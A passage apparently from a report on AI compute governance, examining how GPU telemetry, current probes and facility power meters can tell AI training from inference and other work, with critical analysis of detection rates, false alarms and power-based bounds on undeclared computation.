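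Many of these runs also execute ordinary computer code. A model learning to program might write some code, run it, read the error message and try again. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for this kind of training, counts the model's messages, its use of tools and the replies from the software environment as one attempt at a task. The code usually runs on CPUs, and the GPUs may have to wait for the result. In measurements of GPU activity, this wait looks much like a gap between customers. Gholipour and colleagues count the wait as part of generation time, so their framework does not time code execution separately. They treat scoring, which can also involve running tests, as a separate phase.

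Generating synthetic data is also ordinary inference on the chip, and it may happen months before the training run or in another building. It overlaps with reinforcement learning, where developers usually discard the model's answers after each update. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats those answers as a second record of what the model has learned, alongside its parameters. The same generated text can be training data, an answer to a customer or both, depending on how someone uses it afterwards, which chip measurements can't show.

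Fine-tuning goes through the same steps as pre-training, but usually with far fewer chips. Some methods leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small number of extra ones. If the extra parameters amount to 1% of a 70-billion-parameter model, the gradients shrink from 140 GB to 1.4 GB. The chips also do less arithmetic, about 4 FLOP per parameter per token, because they no longer calculate gradients for the original parameters. A detector that looks for huge exchanges of gradients could easily miss this kind of training.

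AI video generation is inference with high arithmetic intensity. According to Baseten's *Calculating Inference Bottlenecks*, arithmetic usually limits the speed of image and video generation, while memory usually limits the speed of text generation. A video service can therefore look more like training than a chatbot does. It also may not use the GPU's video circuits. Nvidia's main AI chips have no video encoder, so Nvidia's software for serving models compresses generated video on the CPU.

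Games on home computers now include small neural networks. AMD's Pomianowski (2025) presented a gaming chip that has matrix circuits next to its ray-tracing and video hardware, partly so that a game can draw a frame at low resolution and use a neural network to fill in the detail. The matrix circuits would be active while such a game runs, but the job is still mostly rendering.

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that a website shows, keep huge tables of numbers about users and items. They spend much of their time looking up entries in these tables, so memory and network speed often matter more than arithmetic. Companies retrain them frequently because people's interests change. This retraining computes gradients and updates parameters, as other AI training does, and it can occupy a lot of hardware. The tests in Nvidia's introduction to the H100, for example,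 included a recommender model on 128 chips. Regulators looking for the most capable general-purpose models would want to exclude recommender training, but they could not do so just by detecting parameter updates.

### Are training and inference converging?

Because of these overlaps, some argue that training and inference are becoming the same thing. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text with the same software that companies use to serve customers. Finished models also reason for longer, so some of the computation that improves performance has moved from training to inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists this shift among the ways a developer could avoid a training threshold. If the trend continues, rules and detectors built around long pre-training runs will cover less and less of what makes models capable.

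Only training changes a model's parameters. However much text a reinforcement learning run generates, it eventually has to calculate gradients, keep activations and optimizer state in memory, and update the model. It also has to send the new parameters to the chips that generate the next answers. For a model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, that transfer is 140 GB per copy in every round. A chatbot server, by contrast, can load a model once and keep it unchanged for weeks. Gholipour and colleagues point out another difference, which is that the generation software in reinforcement learning has to record the probability the model assigned to each token, and these probabilities have to match those the training software calculates.

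The reply is right about the hardware if the observer can see all of it. Developers often put generation and parameter updates on separate groups of chips so that neither has to wait for the other. An observer who could inspect only the generating group would see what looks like a busy chatbot with few outside users, and the best clue that it was part of training would be the regular arrival of new parameters. The traffic between the two groups would be much stronger evidence, if the observer could follow it.

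Even a perfect detector of parameter updates would not be enough to track a model's capability, because a laboratory can make a finished model more capable by giving it far more computation for each question, without changing its parameters.

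## Identifying jobs from the chip's own counters

GPUs report how busy they are, how much memory is in use, how much power they draw and how hot they are. Engineers call these readings telemetry and collect them to find faults and wasted capacity. The readings also reflect some of the differences described in the last section, such as training's steady memory use and repeated steps, without revealing a customer's code or data. Researchers have therefore built classifiers, programs that use telemetry to identify what kind of job a GPU is running. In small tests in 2026, one classifier was right about 98% of the time.

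### How to build a classifier

The obvious approach is to write rules. KempnerPulse, the monitoring tool mentioned earlier, uses them to sort GPUs into 12 categories. It labels a GPU "tensor-heavy compute" if the tensor cores are active at least 50% of the time and the compute units at least 60%. This helps engineers look for bottlenecks, but it does not separate training from inference, because the Kempner Institute explains the label as either deep-learning training or large-scale inference.

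A rule based on arithmetic intensity also fails. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried 286 ways of running models on an H100 without training them. In 101 of these (35%), the intensity was in the same range as for training.

A classifier can instead learn from examples and use changes over time. Rahman and Tajdari built theirs in five steps:

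1. They took nine readings from each GPU once a second.
2. They cut the readings into windows of 30 seconds, with a new window starting every 15 seconds.
3. For each window they calculated 166 features, which are numbers that summarise it. The average, maximum, spread and ten other statistics for each reading account for 117 of them. Others measure patterns over time, such as how closely power follows its own level from five seconds earlier, which helps to reveal a repeating cycle.
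4. They labelled each window with the kind of job it came from and used the labelled windows to train a random forest. This is a collection of decision trees, 400 in this case. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and the forest combines their answers into a probability that the job is training.
5. They tested the forest on runs that they had left out of step 4.

The last step is easy to get wrong because two windows from the same run look very similar, so a classifier trained on one can label the other correctly without having learned anything general about AI training. Rahman and Tajdari put all the windows from a run in either the training set or the test set. But they ran many of their programs several times, so the classifier could still have been trained on an earlier run of the program it was tested on. In a stricter test on undisguised jobs only, they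 held out every run of one program at a time, and average accuracy was 97.6%.

Accuracy combines two kinds of error, missed training and false alarms. The detection rate is the share of training that the classifier flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other work that it wrongly flags. Lowering the probability needed for a flag raises both rates. A regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms than a cloud company that has to explain each one to a customer.

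### The MIT Supercloud dataset

Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that workload classification was likely to be feasible, based in part on a 95% accuracy figure from a computing cluster at MIT. The data came from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), who released recordings of 3,430 labelled jobs in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* and invited other researchers to classify them. The jobs ran on V100s, an older Nvidia chip, which provided seven measurements about nine times a second.

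The task was to use one minute of readings to identify which of 26 neural networks was running. Tang and colleagues' best method was right 93% of the time when the minute came from the middle of the job, but only 82% of the time when it was the first minute, possibly because many jobs begin by loading data in similar ways. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised the best score above 95% by using the whole recording. They divided it into windows and calculated the average or spread of each type of reading in each window.

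Every labelled job in the dataset was AI training, with no inference, rendering or simulation. The 95% figure therefore doesn't measure how well anyone can tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari cite Tang and colleagues as earlier evidence that AI can be distinguished from other computing, but results from this dataset aren't evidence of that.

The figure may be slightly too high even for identifying networks. Many jobs used several GPUs, which produced 19,481 separate recordings. The software Weiss and colleagues used to split these into training and test sets does not keep recordings from the same job together, so some test recordings may come from the same jobs as recordings in the training set.

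Heim and colleagues gave three reasons the result might not carry over to a working cloud. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers would use. They had also tried few combinations of hardware and scale. Finally, even a 5% error rate could be too high if each false alarm meant reporting a customer to a regulator.

Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, studied 75,703 jobs that scientists ran in one month on Perlmutter, a US government supercomputer with A100s. The system recorded each GPU's counters every ten seconds but not which job the GPU was running, so the researchers had to match the times against the scheduler's records. They found that memory speed, rather than arithmetic, limited 81% of the jobs. They did not label the jobs by purpose,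 so their data cannot show how accurate a classifier would be on Perlmutter.

### Rahman and Tajdari's experiment

Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Sabiha Tajdari of the University of Virginia investigated the question that the MIT data left open. They ran training, inference and other jobs on three consumer and six data-centre models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200.

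| Kind of job | Runs | What they included |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 867 | 446 ordinary runs, with models of up to 70 billion parameters, and 421 disguised runs |
| Inference | 352 | 264 with language models, 49 classifying images, 39 with speech, image generation and similar models |
| Other | 185 | 65 scientific, 36 cryptocurrency mining, 36 rendering or video, 34 idle GPUs, 14 miscellaneous |

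The nine readings were GPU utilisation (the share of time the chip had any work), memory utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the chip's connection to the rest of the computer. Nvidia's standard monitoring library provides them for every GPU since its Pascal generation, and collecting them does not measurably slow the job. None of them directly measures tensor core activity.

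Across all nine GPU models, the classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of training, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. It did almost as well with windows of only five seconds. A simpler method that adds up the features with fixed weights reached 89.8% accuracy, so combinations of features must carry much of the information.

Rahman and Tajdari present the 98.2% as a result for undisguised jobs, but it comes from 1,396 runs, and they made only 983 undisguised ones, so it must also include most of the disguised runs. That makes the result more impressive as a measure of detection, but makes it harder to tell how the classifier would do on ordinary customers alone. For them, the 97.6% from the stricter test is probably the better guide.

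The results give little evidence of how well the classifier identifies rendering. Rahman and Tajdari do not report errors separately for the 36 rendering and video runs. Even if the classifier got all 36 right, that would be statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 8%. The runs also repeat the same few programs, which makes them weaker evidence than 36 unrelated jobs.

They also used a smart plug on a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 to check whether the chip's own power readings were accurate. For ordinary jobs, power draw at the wall rose by about 0.97 watts for each extra watt the GPU reported.

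### New chips and disguised jobs

A regulator would want a classifier that still works on new chips. To test for this, Rahman and Tajdari held out each of nine GPU models in turn and trained their classifier on the other eight. Accuracy on the held-out model was 100% for every model except the B200, for which the paper gives both 99.4% and 99.8%. These scores are higher than the overall accuracy of 98.2%, presumably because this test left out the disguised jobs.

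Most of the left-out chips had a similar chip among the other eight. For example, the set included two versions of the A100 that differ mainly in memory. The B200 was the least like the other data-centre chips, and it was the only chip with a score below 100%, though the difference is tiny. Rahman and Tajdari did not include chips from other makers, such as Google, AMD and Huawei, which would be a much harder test.

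Transfer was much weaker when all the training data came from a single GPU model. A classifier trained on one data-centre chip still scored above 90% on the others, but one trained on a consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, which is worse than chance. Rahman and Tajdari consider this irrelevant to regulation because a regulator could collect data from many kinds of chip. That is reasonable for a government, but a researcher with only one gaming card could not count on building a classifier that works for data centres.

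The disguised runs came from five rounds in which Rahman and Tajdari alternately improved the disguises and the classifier. In the last and hardest round, the detection rate for jobs with an unfamiliar disguise fell to between 43% and 87%. Rahman and Tajdari tried disguises for servers with several GPUs in the fourth round but did not include them in the last. The classifier detected those disguises at least 99.6% of the time, even when they were unfamiliar.

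They attribute the better result on servers partly to NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between the GPUs in a server, and write that the classifier learned to recognise its traffic patterns. But none of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier can only have picked up side effects, such as changes in power while chips wait for each other. It is therefore unclear how well the result would hold on servers with different links.

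All of these figures depend on the readings being genuine. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the operator controls the software that collects them, and proposes using a power sensor that belongs to the verifier instead.

### Does training have to use more power?

Rahman and Tajdari expect power readings to remain useful even if people find ways around the other features. Training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, so they conclude that it also uses three times as much energy. They also conclude that nobody can remove this difference without giving up the parameter updates.

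Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as reading a prompt, but it does not necessarily draw more power. Power is energy per second, and a chip that does three times as much arithmetic per token can process a third as many tokens per second. Suppose one H100 trains on a million tokens while another reads three million tokens of users' prompts, using a model of the same size. The two chips do about the same amount of arithmetic and could easily take the same time and draw the same power. The token counts differ, but telemetry does not include them.

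Measurements in *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) support this objection. The study recorded GPU power draw ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 runs of serving a model to users. In both kinds of job, adding work raised the power draw only until the chip reached its limit. Beyond that, more work made the job take longer.

Inference can draw nearly as much power as the chip allows. According to *RPU* (2026), H100s used 90% of their rated power while processing prompts and 34% while generating text. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) found that A100s and H100s used 50 to 60% while generating, so the figure for generation depends on the set-up. *WattGPU* (2026) found that when inference runs as a bulk job, most GPUs draw close to their rated power whichever language model they run. A company generating synthetic data would probably run inference in bulk.

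The factor of three is also unreliable for energy per token. Wang and colleagues found that serving 256 requests at once instead of one cut the energy per generated token by a factor of 17 to 72. This is far larger than the difference between a forward pass and a full training step, so generating a token can use more energy than training on one. In the last section's example, an H100 running a 13-billion-parameter model for one user took 7.8 milliseconds per token. Training the same model takes 78 billion FLOP per token, or about 0.23 milliseconds of one chip's time at 34% of peak speed. Even if generating text drew only a third as much power as training, it would use more than ten times as much energy per token.

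Average power is still useful evidence. Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's data centres in which inference drew less power than training, which makes sense if much of that inference was text generation. Changes in power over time may be more informative than the average. Wang and colleagues saw power drop regularly during fine-tuning, whenever the program paused to save a copy of the model. During continuous serving, power rose and fell as the chip switched between processing prompts and generating answers, without falling to the idle level. A classifier can learn such patterns, but they depend on the software, and an inference job could have patterns similar to those of training.

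The total energy a chip uses limits how much arithmetic it can have done, so energy is more useful for estimating the size of a job than for identifying its kind.

### What a 3% false-alarm rate means in practice

Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training. If Rahman and Tajdari's rates apply to whole jobs, the classifier flags 99 of the 100 training jobs. It also flags about 303 of the other 9,900 (3.06%). About a quarter of the 402 alarms are correct.

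In Rahman and Tajdari's own test, 97.4% of alarms were correct. The classifier is the same in both cases, but their figures imply that slightly more than half of the test windows came from training, compared with 1% of the cloud company's jobs. When training is rare, false alarms on even a small percentage of other jobs can outnumber the training jobs.

| Jobs examined | Training jobs among them | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
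|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 150 | 50 | 49 | 3 | 94% |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.11% for nine out of ten alarms to be correct, nearly thirty times lower than the measured rate. It is much easier to improve the result by removing jobs too small to matter. In the last row, the company has used its billing records to narrow the 10,000 jobs to 150 large ones. That leaves 49 correct alarms and 3 false ones, few enough for someone to follow up each one.

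At a rate of 3.06%, the 75,703 jobs in Perlmutter's records could produce up to about 2,300 false alarms in a month. A simple size filter that excluded the 64,183 jobs run on a single server with four GPUs would reduce that maximum to about 350.

These sums apply the rates to whole jobs, but Rahman and Tajdari measured them on 30-second windows. A day-long job contains 2,880 non-overlapping windows, and at 3.06% about 88 of them would raise a false alarm. A company that flagged a job after a single alarm would flag almost every long job it ran. It could instead flag a job only if most of its windows looked like training.

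This would remove nearly all the false alarms if the errors were scattered at random, but they probably aren't. A particular video service or simulation may look like training all day, in which case checking more windows would only repeat the same mistake. The figure of 303 false alarms could therefore be far too high or about right, and finding out would require error rates for whole jobs from many different customers.

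### More detailed counters

Programmers use tools called profilers to study the short programs, called kernels, that a job runs on the GPU. Profilers can show what each part of a job does, which readings taken once a second cannot. WAVE, a monitoring system from 2026, uses one of Nvidia's profilers. Rahman and Tajdari write that it reads 24 counters for each kernel and identifies inference jobs with 87 to 93% accuracy, but adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so a job that normally takes a minute would take between 13 and 54 minutes.

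WAVE checks the size of a model that someone is serving, according to sept-usc's *Wave*, the project's code repository, so these numbers don't show that less detailed readings work better than detailed ones. A cloud company might promise customers a model of at least a certain size and then save money by running a smaller one. WAVE searches for a model design that is smaller than promised but still fits the counter readings. If such a design exists, the promise may be false. The tests covered two consumer cards and the H100, and did not involve separating training from inference.

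Such detail could help answer questions that ordinary telemetry can't, but collecting it slows the job at least thirteenfold, which rules out continuous use. An inspector might instead profile a few seconds of a job after an alarm.

The counters that Perlmutter collects from every GPU fall between these extremes. They cover the activity of the tensor cores and of the circuits for 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers, as well as traffic over NVLink. Cankur and colleagues used them to estimate the arithmetic intensity of live jobs, by multiplying the chip's peak arithmetic and memory speeds by the share of time each part was active. Some facilities collect such counters more often. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), for example, used per-second readings from a university cluster that runs both training and inference. Adding these counters to Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings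 would probably improve the classifier, especially at separating AI from simulations that use 64-bit numbers.

### From eight GPUs to a frontier run

Rahman and Tajdari never used more than eight GPUs at once, and their 1,404 runs took about 65 hours in total, or less than three minutes each on average. A frontier training run can use tens of thousands of chips for months.

Some of what the classifier learned should carry over, because each chip in a large run still goes through forward passes, backward passes and updates. The repetition might be easier to see in a large run because its steps can take longer. A small model can complete many training steps in a second, too many for once-a-second readings to separate. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,024 H100s, a step took about five seconds, enough for five readings. A large run also produces readings from thousands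 of chips that speed up and slow down together.

But scale also changes the readings. On Perlmutter, GPU utilisation averaged about 47% for jobs with 33 to 512 GPUs, while the median for larger jobs was only about 20%. Cankur and colleagues think the chips in the largest jobs may spend more time waiting for each other. Most frontier developers work hard to avoid this, so their runs may look different from both the Perlmutter jobs and the eight-GPU tests.

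The mix of jobs is a bigger problem than the number of chips. Film rendering doesn't use 50,000 AI chips, so at that scale a classifier mainly has to separate an AI company's training from its inference. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test inference for many users at once, which is what a large chatbot service does all day. The 3.06% false-alarm rate therefore doesn't cover the job that a classifier at that scale would most often have to recognise as harmless. Their breakdown of training runs also has no category for reinforcement learning, which has become much more important, so the 98.9% detection rate doesn't cover it.

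Better tests would need labelled recordings from very large jobs, which few organisations run. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies with similar hardware pool their recordings. They also suggest that these companies use a classifier to check what customers declare about their jobs, and look more closely whenever the result is uncertain.

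## Identifying jobs from electrical power

Transistors use energy each time they switch, so a chip draws more power when more of its circuits are working. An inspector can measure that power from outside the chip, without relying on readings from the operator's software. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports about 72 watts for an idle H100 and 696 watts for one under a stress test. Power also varies within a job, because matrix multiplication keeps large parts of the chip switching, and those parts switch much less while the chip waits for memory or for another chip. A job that alternates between the two produces a pattern in the current.

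An inspector could look for the pattern in two main places, using a probe clamped around the wires that feed one GPU or a meter on the supply to a whole building. The probe can take millions of readings a second and picks up fine details of one chip's work, but covering 10,000 GPUs would take 10,000 probes. A single meter covers the building, but it records only the total power, after power supplies and other equipment have smoothed out the fastest changes.

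### The rhythm of training

While the chips in a large training run exchange gradients, they do little arithmetic, so they draw less power. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) shows an H100's power draw falling by 80% almost instantly, and estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while communicating. Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia consider these swings serious enough to need special equipment and software, which they describe in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025).

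The swings are visible from outside because the chips' power draw rises and falls together. If 10,000 GPUs each swing by 200 watts in step, the building's load swings by 2 megawatts. If they swing at unrelated times, most of the changes cancel out and the load varies by only about 20 kilowatts, because the combined variation grows with the square root of the number of chips. When Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 to 16 servers with four H100s each, the variation in power rose in proportion to the number of servers, which suggests the chips were swinging in step.

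A large swing in power is not always a sign of parameter updates. Training an image generator on 16 servers moved the load between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, and the widest swings came while the program was testing the model by generating images.

A GPU that trains a model alone doesn't have to wait for other chips, but its power use still follows a recognisable pattern at each step. In fine-tuning runs, Wang and colleagues saw a short stretch of high power during each forward pass, then a longer and more variable backward pass. Unlike inference, training then shows a brief dip in power during the optimizer update, which is limited mainly by memory speed.

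### A probe on one GPU

Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp tested how well a probe can pick up these differences in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that senses the magnetic field of a changing current. They clamped it around the supply wires of one H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary jobs.

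| Kind of job | Recordings | What they included |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 510 | 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each trained in three ways |
| Inference | 170 | The same 17 models reading prompts |
| Not AI | 250 | 24 short test programs, such as sorting or multiplying matrices, and an idle GPU |

From each recording, the researchers calculated 30 features, most of which describe how strongly the current varied at different frequencies. One random forest classified the job as AI or not, and another classified AI jobs as training or inference. On models not used to train the forests, the answer was right 97% of the time, whereas calling every recording "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second, so the very fast readings were mostly unnecessary.

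The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. The coil detects only changes in current, so the update appears as a moment when the current fluctuates less, not as a lower reading in watts.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned only from the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule to check for the optimizer dip. In tests with on-chip telemetry, one kind of disguise was also much harder to detect than the rest.

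The ordinary recordings omit many GPU uses. The non-AI programs repeat one simple operation, and none of them is a rendering job, a cryptocurrency miner or a complete simulation. The inference recordings contain no text generation, which takes up much of a chatbot's running time. Every training recording contains at least one complete optimizer update. But a step in a large run can take five seconds or more, so a five-second recording could capture only part of an update, and an inspector would need longer recordings.

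A later test suggests that these gaps matter. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two published versions of the classifier to new recordings from the same model of GPU and the same type of probe. The version that had learned from disguised training labelled all of the ordinary prompt reading as training. The other version wrongly flagged only 2.4% of it, but missed all of one kind of disguised training. The test was harsh, because Kimpson's language model had only 168 million parameters and the recording equipment was not identical. But a regulator would face larger differences between data centres.

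### Learning only the permitted work

A classifier needs examples of training, ideally including disguises, and an inspector cannot think of every disguise in advance. Kimpson's own method does not need any examples of training. The operator declares which jobs a GPU will run, and the monitor flags everything that does not look like them:

1. The verifier records the current during each declared job. Kimpson used three: generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle.
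2. A program called an isolation forest learns from these recordings in five-second windows, with 25 features for each. It repeatedly splits the windows into groups at random values of randomly chosen features. An unusual window ends up alone after only a few splits, so the number of splits gives a score for how unusual it is.
3. A separate set of recordings of declared work sets the threshold, at a score that 5% of its windows exceed.
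4. During monitoring, a new window starts every second, and an alarm begins when three out of five windows in a row exceed the threshold.

Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 GPU for 23.4 hours while it ran declared work, training and other jobs. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows, disguised or not. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 episodes of disguised training that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of three seconds.

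An alarm shows only that the GPU is doing something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the GPU ran harmless non-AI programs that were missing from the declaration. The monitor therefore suits an agreement that requires operators to declare everything, but it would be useless to a cloud company whose customers can run whatever they like.

The method also depends heavily on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left all idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. An inspector would notice that failure immediately. It would be much worse if training got into the recordings, because the monitor could then treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and later run some training themselves, as similar as possible to the declared work, to check that the monitor still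 detects it.

A short recording is not enough either. With a reference made from about four minutes of text generation, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of the same job on other days. Kimpson's full reference covered several days, but only one small model. A company that serves hundreds of models would have to declare far more kinds of work, and a monitor that accepts them all may well become less sensitive to training.

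### From one alarm to 27,000

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That sounds tolerable for one GPU, but a large data centre has many:

1. In a day, 10,000 GPUs run for 240,000 GPU-hours.
2. At one alarm every 8.8 hours, they would produce about 27,000 alarms a day, or 19 a minute.

No inspectorate could follow up that many. But one alarm in 8.8 hours is too little evidence to estimate the rate precisely. If alarms occur independently, it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in about 350 hours to one in about 1.6 hours, or between roughly 700 and 150,000 alarms a day for 10,000 GPUs.

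The estimate is even weaker for busy GPUs. The test GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the alarm came while it was idle. The test day included only about 28 minutes of declared text generation, with no alarms, and no declared prompt reading. From those 28 minutes, Kimpson calculates an upper limit of 6.3 alarms an hour, or 1.5 million a day across 10,000 GPUs, but the true rate could be close to zero.

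A longer test could settle this. Suppose inspectors could handle one false alarm per GPU per year, or about 27 a day for 10,000 GPUs. To show that the rate is no higher, the test would need about three GPU-years of declared work without an alarm. A thousand GPUs could provide that in 26 hours, which is realistic for a cloud company but not for a researcher with one chip.

Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms, because a training run large enough to matter would trigger alarms on many GPUs at once. This would remove most false alarms if they happened at random, but not if they had a shared cause, such as a software update that changed the current on every GPU at the same time.

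### Metering a whole facility

A building meter avoids the need for thousands of probes. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied what such a meter could detect. They simulated the power because they had no recordings from a real facility. In most of their simulations, one job uses 90% of the AI power, and smaller training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The main job is either inference, with irregular power, or a training run that repeats its cycle about once a second, with power falling by about 30% in the low part of each cycle.

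A perfectly steady rhythm would be easy to find, because a standard calculation that splits the readings into frequencies would show a peak at the rhythm's frequency. But real training runs speed up and slow down, for example when a chip overheats, which spreads the peak across nearby frequencies. So the researchers used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, calculates the frequencies in each piece, and looks for a strong peak that moves only a little from one piece to the next.

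With a threshold that gave false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training. A simpler search for a fixed peak detected 98% when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging each reading over a full second reduced detection just as much. If the power rhythm repeats once a second, each of those readings covers a whole cycle, so they all come out nearly the same. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover every rhythm in the search.

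Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight disguises at a total of 46 settings. The method detected at least 95% of five-minute periods at 43 of those settings, but only 27% with the hardest disguise they found. Over a whole day, it still caught 87% of runs with that disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

How well these detection rates apply to real training depends partly on how long each training step takes. The search covered rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, but a run with five-second steps has a rhythm of 0.2 cycles a second. Jensen and colleagues work with a power trace whose largest dips are even further apart, at about 22 seconds. A verifier could search for slower rhythms by using longer pieces of a power trace, but the published detection rates do not cover that.

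The simulations also leave out reinforcement learning, where the usual training rhythm might appear only during parameter updates, which are separated by long periods of text generation.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because the method detects any regular cycle, not just those caused by training. Bulk inference can repeat similar batches. Wang and colleagues found a regular cycle in a chatbot-style service when the number of requests in progress stayed constant, because many answers finished together and new requests replaced them. Large simulations also alternate between calculating and exchanging data. An A100's power management can itself produce a cycle that repeats 0.31 to 0.45 times per second.

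An inspector could list the known rhythms of each building and discount them. The 1% figure comes from the researchers' own model of inference, which they did not check against measurements. Wang and colleagues found that the timing of users' requests changed the power pattern of inference more than any other factor they tested, so a real service's pattern could be quite different from the model's.

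### Batteries, power smoothing and shared buildings

Grid companies do not want a customer whose demand jumps by megawatts every second, so data centre operators have ordinary reasons to remove the rhythm that could identify a job from meter readings. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) mentions connection requirements that limit how strongly a large customer's demand can oscillate.

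One solution is to store energy in batteries beside each rack of servers, as the EasyRider system built by Jensen and colleagues does. When the rack's power suddenly drops, the batteries charge, so the demand on the grid changes gradually over 30 seconds or more. A once-a-second rhythm would almost disappear from the readings of a meter at the building's entrance.

Software can do something similar by giving the GPUs extra work during pauses. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a survey of data-centre power systems, treats this as a supplement to other measures. But *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that such software, running continuously, completely removed the training pulses from a region-scale cluster. Nvidia also lets operators of its GB200 chips set a minimum power level and limit how fast power changes.

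If batteries smooth the power draw, an inspector can still detect the rhythm of training by measuring power between the batteries and the chips. A meter on the batteries would also work, since they have to charge and discharge in time with the training. Running extra work during pauses in training is a bigger problem because it also evens out the power at the chip. A fast probe on the GPU might still distinguish the extra work from the training, but none of the probe studies tested this.

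The power signal is harder to interpret when several training runs share a building, because their power swings have different rhythms and can reinforce each other at one moment and cancel at the next. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds so that their swings partly cancel, which would reduce the need for batteries.

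In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the meter could still detect the main run when that run used only a fifth of the AI power. But a building's total power does not show which tenant is producing a rhythm. If some tenants are allowed to fine-tune models or run small training jobs, their rhythms could also set off the detector. Separate meters for each room or row of servers would help if tenants do not share those rooms or rows.

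### How much computation a power reading leaves possible

Total energy limits how much arithmetic a chip can have done, as the last section noted, but the limit turns out to be very loose:

total energy = number of operations × energy per operation + overhead

A power meter measures only the total power drawn. The energy per operation depends on the length of the numbers, the chip's voltage and even the values of the numbers, because multiplying by zero switches fewer transistors. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on an A100, a 25-fold range. Number format accounted for most of this variation, but the energy per operation still varied by a factor of two among jobs using the same 16-bit format.

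From these measurements they calculated how much undeclared work a power reading could not rule out, even if the verifier knows that the declared job ran and in which number format. Their worst-case bound is 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in that format over the same period. The bound can exceed 1 because an A100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In the worst case, the declared 16-bit job needs 42% of the time, and 8-bit work in the other 58% would amount to 1.16 times the 16-bit capacity.

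This bound combines the least favourable value of every unknown, so possibly no real job can reach it. In an experiment on real chips, Kimpson and colleagues fitted in undeclared work equal to 41% of capacity without using more energy than an honest job could have. The true worst case therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

The bound falls if the verifier knows more. The last column of the table applies the bound to 10,000 A100s running for 90 days. This assumes that the result for one chip also holds for many, which the researchers leave as an open question.

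| What the verifier knows or assumes (each row adds to the one above) | Bound, as a share of capacity | Operations on 10,000 A100s in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared job | 1.16 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| The energy the declared job needs, from running it again | 0.34 | 8.2 × 10^24 |
| Any undeclared work resembles one of two measured language-model calculations | 0.071 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
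| The chip was already warm and in use | 0.059 | 1.4 × 10^24 |

(Some of these could be operations on whole numbers, which are not strictly FLOP.)

In the first row, the uncertainty alone is nearly three times the European threshold of 10^25. The 41% the researchers achieved in practice would come to almost exactly 10^25. The later rows look much better, but they depend on knowing the chip's clock speed, which is closely linked to its voltage. Verifiers have no practical way to observe the clock speed yet, and without it, rerunning the declared job leaves the bound at about 1.

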